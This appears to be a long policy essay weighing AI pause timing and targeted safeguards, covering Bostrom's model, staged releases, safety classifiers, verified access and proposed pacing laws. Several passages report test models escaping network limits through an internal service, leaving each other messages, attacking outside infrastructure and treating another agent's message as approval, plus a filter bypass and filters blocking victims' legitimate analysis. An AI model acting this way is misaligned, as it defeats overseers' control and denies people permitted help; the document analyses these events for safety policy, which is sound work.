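In one scenario, the system is five years away and risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, the best plan in the model would be to have it immediately and then pause for about four years. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to develop the capability quickly and slow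 down before full deployment.

The advice assumes that the finished system is reasonably safe during the pause. In the model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch. The break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI prototype, is a reason to doubt this assumption. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous around this time, but he treats the extra danger as a higher background death rate, which shortens the best pause. Danger from the undeployed system itself would instead be a reason to slow down before building it.

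Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Work could move to less careful developers or to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving, capabilities could jump when the pause ended, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the stages in between. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and says his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

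### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom's model counts only people now alive, which largely determines its answer. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this choice very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter greatly. Bostrom replies that he doesn't think the narrower view is right all things considered, but that it is one part of a more plausible view and its implications are worth working out separately. He also argues that what governments do is closer to benefiting their living citizens than to benefiting all possible future people.

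That is a reason to write the paper, but not to base policy on its results. Even someone who cares only about people alive today would have to count what those people care about. In the discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that the calculation leaves out ordinary wishes, such as for one's children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. Kulveit adds that in the surgery comparison a planner decides on the patient's behalf. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours a longer wait and concern for elderly parents a shorter one, and that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it. Even so, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone the way a patient can refuse surgery.

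A small concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. One reader recalculated the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With an initial risk of 20% and risk falling by 10% a year, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, still 25 times today's figure, and the chance of catastrophe at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

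A planner who cared only about whether humanity survives would wait longer still. If other causes had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, that planner would wait until the chance of an AI catastrophe fell to about 0.9%, which would take 29 years. The deaths of living people during those years would not affect the decision. Defenders of Bostrom's approach object to this because enormous numbers of possible people can make everyone alive today seem negligible. The facts about AI are the same in both calculations, so the choice between 8 months and 29 years depends almost entirely on how much weight future people get.

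In footnote 21, Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic objects that, in Bostrom's first model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as good as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing horrifying. The critic argues that the 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares about humanity's future, because it would probably leave no survivors.

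Bostrom replies that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include diminishing returns to extra years of life. He also sees a moral difference between deliberately killing a random group of people and allowing technology to proceed, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The critic responds that the later models lead to the same kind of comparison with smaller numbers. For example, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the second model is when the risk of catastrophe is still 32%.

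The footnote argument doesn't change Bostrom's arithmetic, but it shows that a higher average lifespan isn't enough to justify imposing a risk. The moral distinction he draws is also weaker than it looks, because a developer who launches a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone does more than fail to intervene.

The model also makes little allowance for medical progress without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such progress could matter greatly. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because fewer people would die in that time than now die in 10 years. One critic complains that he never estimates how likely such progress is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. Bostrom replies that progress on ageing has been slow so far. He also thinks weaker AI might speed it up, which he gives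 as another reason to pause late.

This objection affects the choice between a uniform slowdown and targeted caution. If existing AI models, or narrow systems built for medical research, can find many of the cures, governments could delay the most dangerous systems without losing most of the lives that AI might save. A uniform slowdown would hold back those medical tools as well. If only superintelligence can deliver the cures, any targeted restriction on the dangerous systems would also delay the cures.

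### How risk aversion changes the answer

Most forecasts of AI's benefits concern income more than lifespan, and people value extra income less as they get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. In the model, a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year raises income but carries a chance that humanity dies out. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of the resulting income.

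In the main example, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and Stanford Graduate School of Business gives the yearly chance of extinction as 1%. Jones first uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of income is equally valuable. If *g* is the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction and *v* the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, the best length of use is

$$T^*=\frac{1}{\delta}-\frac{v}{g}$$

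With *v* at 6, this is 100 − 60 = 40 years. By then, income has risen about 55-fold, and the chance that humanity has died out is about 33%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the formula would give a negative number and the planner would never use AI.

The answer changes just as much if extra income loses its value faster. Economists measure this rate with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. The table uses the same growth, yearly risk and value of life.

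| Relative risk aversion | Best length of use | Total chance of extinction | Rise in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | 55-fold |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 57% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, a person's utility is 6 at today's income and could never exceed 7, however rich they became. Even unlimited wealth, available immediately, would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Someone this cautious would give up a lot of growth to make AI slightly safer.

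Jones's planner would tolerate much more risk if AI could reduce mortality, as Bostrom notes in his summary of this work. A person with plenty of money may have little use for more, but would still value extra years in which to enjoy it. This helps explain why risk aversion has only a modest effect in Bostrom's model, although he also uses a much lower coefficient, 0.26. Most of the case against a long delay depends on AI producing cures, so evidence about how much AI will help medicine matters more than forecasts of economic growth.

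Jones's planner can't pause for safety research and has no source of growth besides AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option to pause and another source of growth. A coding error affected the original results on pausing. The program could settle on the best choice among nearby options and miss a better one further away. A correction in August 2025 reported that some of the best pauses were longer than zero.

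### Waiting for safer self-driving cars

Researchers have estimated the harm from broad caution about other technologies. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, published *The Enemy of Good*, a study of self-driving cars. They compared allowing the cars onto US roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

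Kalra and Groves simulated these policies in hundreds of possible futures, which differed in how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. The early start saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The main reason is that human drivers are dangerous. About 37,000 people a year were dying on US roads at the time, so replacing every driver with one that was 10% safer would have saved about 3,700 lives a year. The cars could also keep improving while in use.

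In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a safety comparison covering 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven up to January. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The record was still too short to compare deaths alone, because driving in the US results in roughly one death per 80 million miles.

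So in at least some cities, cars met something close to the stricter standards within eight years of the study. We can't infer from this how many lives an earlier start would have saved, because we don't know when a car that was 10% safer first became available. Waymo also began in selected parts of a few cities and expanded gradually, which is a form of targeted caution and matches neither policy in the study.

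An early start can also lead to a longer delay. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business the next year. A model in which more driving always leads to better cars leaves out setbacks like this.

The study is a good reason to compare a new AI system with the harm it would replace rather than with perfection. A hospital considering an AI that reads scans can measure how often its doctors miss a tumour, but nobody can measure a comparable baseline for a system that might escape human control. Car crashes are also frequent enough that wide use would reveal a problem quickly.

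### Closing Japan's nuclear plants

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant led Japan to shut down all its reactors, including those the tsunami had not damaged. Utilities replaced the lost power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated how many people died as a result.

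They used the fact that prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. They first estimated how much higher prices reduced electricity use, and then how much this increased deaths in very cold weather, when people need heating. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities. These cities held 28% of the population, so the national figure was probably higher. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and an estimate of about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation.

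The study shows that a broad precaution can cause deaths far from the original danger, in this case by raising electricity prices. It leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would make the shutdown look worse, and any accident the shutdown prevented, which would make it look better. It also can't separate the effect of the closure from the government's failure to protect people from the consequences. Help with winter heating bills might have prevented many of the deaths even with the reactors shut down.

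Japan withdrew a technology that people already depended on, which is more like switching off a widely used AI model than delaying a new one. With a delay, people would mostly miss out on improvements. That loss could still be very large, but it is harder to measure than deaths during a cold winter.

Neither self-driving cars nor nuclear power stations threatened irreversible harm to the whole world. In both cases researchers could compare two death tolls of roughly similar size. With eight billion people alive, a precaution that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, six times the Japanese estimate. That makes even a very harmful delay look worthwhile, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor object to multiplying such unreliable probability estimates by billions of lives.

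## Applying targeted restrictions to models and agents

Short of withholding a whole model, a developer can restrict it in five main ways: releasing it in stages, blocking certain subjects, reserving the most dangerous functions for verified users, limiting the tools it can use, and having a person approve particular actions. Each restriction deals with a different kind of uncertainty, so most recent releases combine several.

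### Releasing in stages

Staged release suits a developer who knows what a model can do but not how people will use it. OpenAI made the practice well known in February 2019 with its language model GPT-2. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI (2019) said it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

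Researchers used those nine months to study the model. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this was weak reassurance because people who spread machine-written text under a false name leave little sign that a machine wrote it.

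The delay also depended on nobody else repeating the work. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-sized copy of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI couldn't have recalled any version of GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can go back a stage if something goes wrong, which makes staged release much more useful. Even then, the early stages would probably not reveal a rare harm like the one in the running example.

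### Blocking subjects when a danger can't be ruled out

A developer may also be unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic (2025) said it had clearly ruled out this capability for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that Opus 4 had it. It adopted the protections anyway. They included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those on a narrow set of weapons-related subjects. Anthropic also added security measures to make the model harder to steal.

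OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI (2025) rated the agent "High" for biological and chemical danger, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so and called the rating precautionary. Because of the rating, OpenAI monitored conversations about biology more closely. It gave the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5 the following month.

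Both decisions fit the running example, where removing the dangerous function is worthwhile unless tests can bring the chance of harm below about 0.27%.

A block fails when the developer draws its boundary in the wrong place. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it was no longer certain that blocking only a narrow list of weapons subjects was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they were better than sophisticated protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology questions in Fable 5 at launch, and accepted that this would frustrate many legitimate users.

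### Reserving a capability for verified users

Classifiers are harder to use in cybersecurity, because a bank's security team and a thief may both ask a model to find flaws in the bank's software. Verification addresses this by checking who is asking.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing a model this good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix flaws first.

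Large companies benefited quickly. After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a later count by Anthropic of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

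Open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, fared much worse because volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to write patches.

The gap later widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November. Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed, 15 of them since early September. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring files, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service because they didn't consider them vulnerabilities.

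These figures understate what Glasswing achieved. The ledger omits flaws that partners find and quietly patch in their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). A newer count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) lists 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about 12%. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The head start helped organisations that could repair their own software much more than it helped projects without enough people to do the work.

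VulnCheck also questions whether the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. It tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had discovered and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is a good reason not to assume every flaw is likely to be exploited, but it is weaker evidence that the restriction was unnecessary, since Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers could use them.

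In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a separate programme for security professionals, which gives vetted teams three tiers of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The Hacker News reports results for two of the tiers on 50 test tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for users outside the programme, 46 for those with "Defense Access", and none for those with "Red Team Access", who attack systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. The model completed 34 of the tasks for Red Team users, the same number as with no safeguards.

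Safety in the Red Team tier depends mainly on admitting the right people and catching any who misuse their access. Someone who steals an account, or a dishonest employee who already has one, could be as dangerous as if they had been given the model without restrictions. Strict vetting also excludes useful defenders. For example, Anthropic lets independent researchers and volunteer maintainers apply only for Defense Access.

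The running example gives a rough standard for vetting users. The dangerous function provides 0.12 units of benefit and 0.9 units of expected harm. If the developer never expects to clear it for everyone, opening it to verified users is worthwhile only when they cause less than about 13% as much harm per unit of benefit as the public would.

### Releasing Fable 5 to the public

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June 2026, 18 days after writing that no company had strong enough safeguards. It said months of work had since made the safeguards ready. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. When a classifier flags a Fable request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

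Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable's classifiers are supposed to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk uses that can be legitimate, such as breaking into a system to test its security. They allow many lower-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but block a large fraction as a precaution. They are supposed to allow benign work such as debugging.

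Anthropic calls the extra blocking a safety margin. The classifiers only let a request through if it looks very clearly safe, so they also block some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Unlike with many margins proposed for AI, a developer can measure this one's drawback by counting the harmless requests it blocks.

Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so a restriction on some users had kept everyone from using it for nearly three weeks.

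Anthropic argued that the reported bypass technique was minor, since weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, in effect widening its safety margin to satisfy concerns about the bypass. The classifier also flags more ordinary programming requests.

### What the filters block and what they cost

Developers can now report both sides of this trade-off, but they rarely measure them the same way. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early system for blocking weapons-related answers on 10,000 automated attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. The table compares these two systems with the safeguards on Fable.

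| Safeguard | Evidence of protection | Effect on legitimate use and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, January 2025 | Blocked 95.6% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for an unprotected model | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing cost by 23.7% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | Human testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours | Refused 0.05% of requests and added about 1% to computing cost |
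| Fable 5, June 2026 | Allowed no progress on offensive cyber tasks when nobody tried to evade it | Sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | Blocked over 99% of attempts with one reported technique | Flagged more harmless coding requests |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | As robust as Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic | Blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests |

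Filters for narrow subjects now affect very few requests (0.05%). Fable's filters affect far more people (5% of sessions) because they cover much broader subjects. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one session can contain many requests.

The latest improvement has been uneven. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity but only 40% in biology. A weaker filter would also block less, so the drop is evidence of better accuracy only if protection stayed the same, as Anthropic claims.

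The protection figures don't measure the chance that a determined attacker will fail. The 95.6% comes from automated attacks, and skilled people can look for approaches that a test left out. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing every such technique is probably impossible, so it aims to make attacks slow and costly enough to detect. To help with detection, it also began keeping business customers' Fable and Mythos data for 30 days, which gives those customers somewhat less privacy.

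Sending blocked requests to a weaker model is better for users than refusing them, but the weaker model then has to be safe too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker model. The filters also lowered Fable 5.1's score on the Terminal-Bench benchmark by about 5.1 points, in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

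Over-refusal can harm the people the safeguards are meant to protect. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked the analysis. It was reasonable for the filters to flag attack code, but in this case the requests came from the victims.

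In the running example, a filter gains 0.009 units for each additional percentage point of the dangerous function's harm it blocks and loses about 0.011 for each percentage point of harmless use it refuses. Refusing 5% of harmless use would therefore lose 0.054 units, so the developer should accept those refusals only if they block at least 6% more of the function's harm. The loss is smaller if users receive a useful answer from another model.

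Developers can also reduce false alarms by hiding a filter, because hidden filters are harder for attackers to probe. Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's restriction on work to develop frontier language models. In a message quoted by Willison, it told users that invisible safeguards could be narrower and quicker to release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible after users complained. When a restriction is hidden, a researcher can't tell whether it caused a poor answer or the model simply couldn't do better.

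### Limiting tools and outputs

A developer who can't judge a user's intentions can still limit what the user gets out of a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this approach in Claude Security, a product for business customers. A customer selects some of its own code, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't talk to Mythos directly or ask it to write an attack, and a person must approve each patch. This lets more defenders benefit from the model without passing the vetting for direct access.

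The product can still do harm, because attackers can use a list of flaws too. It is safest when customers scan only code they control.

Limits on tools can also protect an agent's user. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it left out ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations so that a malicious web page couldn't trick the agent into revealing them. This made the agent less convenient, but it could still browse and run code. Such limits fail when a permitted tool can do more than its designers realised, or when an agent can combine harmless tools to do harm.

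### Approving an agent's actions

Even with limited tools, an agent may misunderstand what its user wants. Human approval lets the user check an action before the agent takes it. The simplest rule is to require approval for every step, but people stop paying close attention when they get too many prompts.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 93% of permission prompts. They could be approving prompts without reading them, or most of the agent's proposals could be good. Other behaviour suggests that constantly approving prompts wears people down. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns,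 compared with 5% for beginners, so many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

People's responses to warnings also depend on what the warnings are about, so they can dismiss many and still take others seriously. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users ignored roughly 70% of warnings about insecure connections but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing.

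The main alternative is to require approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. These appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated in its study of autonomy that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer service were irreversible.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, eight of them irreversible, and its user has the patience to review 50 approval requests carefully. If every action needs approval and the user's 50 careful reviews fall at random, they will cover an average of 0.4 irreversible actions. If only irreversible actions need approval, the user can carefully review all eight. Even if the software mislabels two of the eight as reversible, the user can still review the other six.

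The comparison assumes that the irreversible step causes the harm. But an agent can also cause harm through many steps that each look minor, and a person who sees only the last step may not understand what led to it. Reversibility also depends on the situation. An agent can close a file it has read, but it can't make a private detail secret again once the wrong person has seen it. Software therefore needs to track where information goes, as Doshi and colleagues propose for their calendar agent, as well as which commands the agent runs.

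Automated checks can cover the steps that people don't examine. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to review an agent's actions and block those that seem dangerous or exceed what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone too far. That miss rate may be acceptable for changes to a draft that the user can restore, but it is too high for deleting a company's only records, so a person should still approve actions like that.

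Approval also has to come from somebody with the authority to give it. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first treated this as permission. An approval system needs a channel that agents can't write to, and the person reviewing requests needs enough information to know when to refuse.

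### Restrictions on internal use

Limits on public release didn't cover the Hugging Face incident, which happened during OpenAI's own tests and mostly involved an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do and decide which protections they would need after release.

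The tests also ran without the instructions and control software that OpenAI adds to its public products. In an evaluation the company created afterwards, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Customers would therefore have used a much better-protected system than OpenAI's researchers did.

Some of this difference is hard to avoid, because a developer can't measure a dangerous capability while blocking it. But a monitor that only flags misbehaviour doesn't interfere with the measurement. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This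 estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight.

The limits on tools also failed. OpenAI had cut off the test environments from the internet but let models install software through an internal service that had internet access. The models found flaws in that service and used it to get online and leave messages for one another.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that people had seen signs of this weeks earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On 5 July, the security team began dealing with an outage that the agents had caused, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. The team rebuilt the service and the tests resumed, but by 8 July agents had restored the message board and were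 back online. A restriction on internal use therefore needs someone who will hear about such signs and has the authority to stop the test.

Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have been impossible. The full test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never answered 198 of them correctly. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents kept trying increasingly risky methods instead of giving up. One narrow precaution for future tests would be to give agents a safe way to stop and reward them for using it. OpenAI has begun training models to do this.

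OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or in evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These targeted measures took time to build. In the meantime, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

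## Designing a slowdown of frontier development

The main reasons for slowing frontier development as a whole are to give developers more time to make the next model safe and to address dangers that arise before release, such as the one behind the break-in at Hugging Face, neither of which can be done by restricting what customers do with a finished model. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development depends on progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how dangerous it is, and "capability restraint", which is the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Restraint matters most when either of the first two has fallen behind.

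### Why more time could help

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It also warned that people might lose control of AI that could fully build its own successors.

More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In August 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. In November, however, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

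In a July 2026 open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, frontier lab employees wrote that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They wanted an international effort to prepare the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

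By one count on the day of publication, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. The letter is good evidence that people at the top of these companies share the concern, but weak evidence about what most employees think, since only people who agreed would sign.

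In September, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down immediately. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

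Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He argues that researchers would have had little to do with the time, because models then couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying such dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models sometimes misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn much more from them.

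This argument works well for technical research but less well for institutions. In 2023 governments could have begun training inspectors or working out how to monitor data centres without waiting for a more capable model. Three years later, the signers of the employee letter were still asking for tools of this kind. But a pause alone wouldn't have produced them, and governments might not have tried to build them until something went wrong.

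### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a US law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The principles are:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use.
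3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** When a model reaches certain capabilities, the government blocks its training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

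The law would be a minimum standard. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the law.

The speed limit is the most direct way to slow the frontier, because it would apply even to a model that had passed every test. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would also cover routine work such as writing code to filter data, so he instead suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

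As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait during which its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work. It also postponed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. Parekh reports that over 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

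The estimates in the table come from members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Most appear in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The last comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
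|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year for the period of very rapid, AI-driven progress |

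Postponing one training run achieves little because the company's research continues, and the next model can benefit from the findings. Staff can also keep making progress with the previous model while they wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six more generations of models to get a delay of 84 days, but he notes that this assumes a company makes no progress while it waits.

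These estimates are very uncertain and come from a group that favours a much longer slowdown. If they are roughly right, a wait of 60 to 90 days might provide only two to five months of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The agency would have to make the wait much longer, or the capability thresholds would have to provide the rest.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Scientific American noted that the call came days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics see such announcements as a way to attract regulation while Anthropic keeps racing.

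Self-interest could also explain why Anthropic waits 14 days instead of 60. The Straits Times saw the difference as a sign of investor pressure. But a company can benefit from a rule that also makes the public safer, so it is better to ask which companies the rule would restrict most. A waiting period restricts the leading company most, because it gains most from using its newest model. A licence that only large companies could afford would protect them from competition and deserve more suspicion.

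The title of the Axios article refers to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to hold back together. This would explain why companies voluntarily adopt short waits but ask the government to impose longer ones on everyone.

### The case for a full pause

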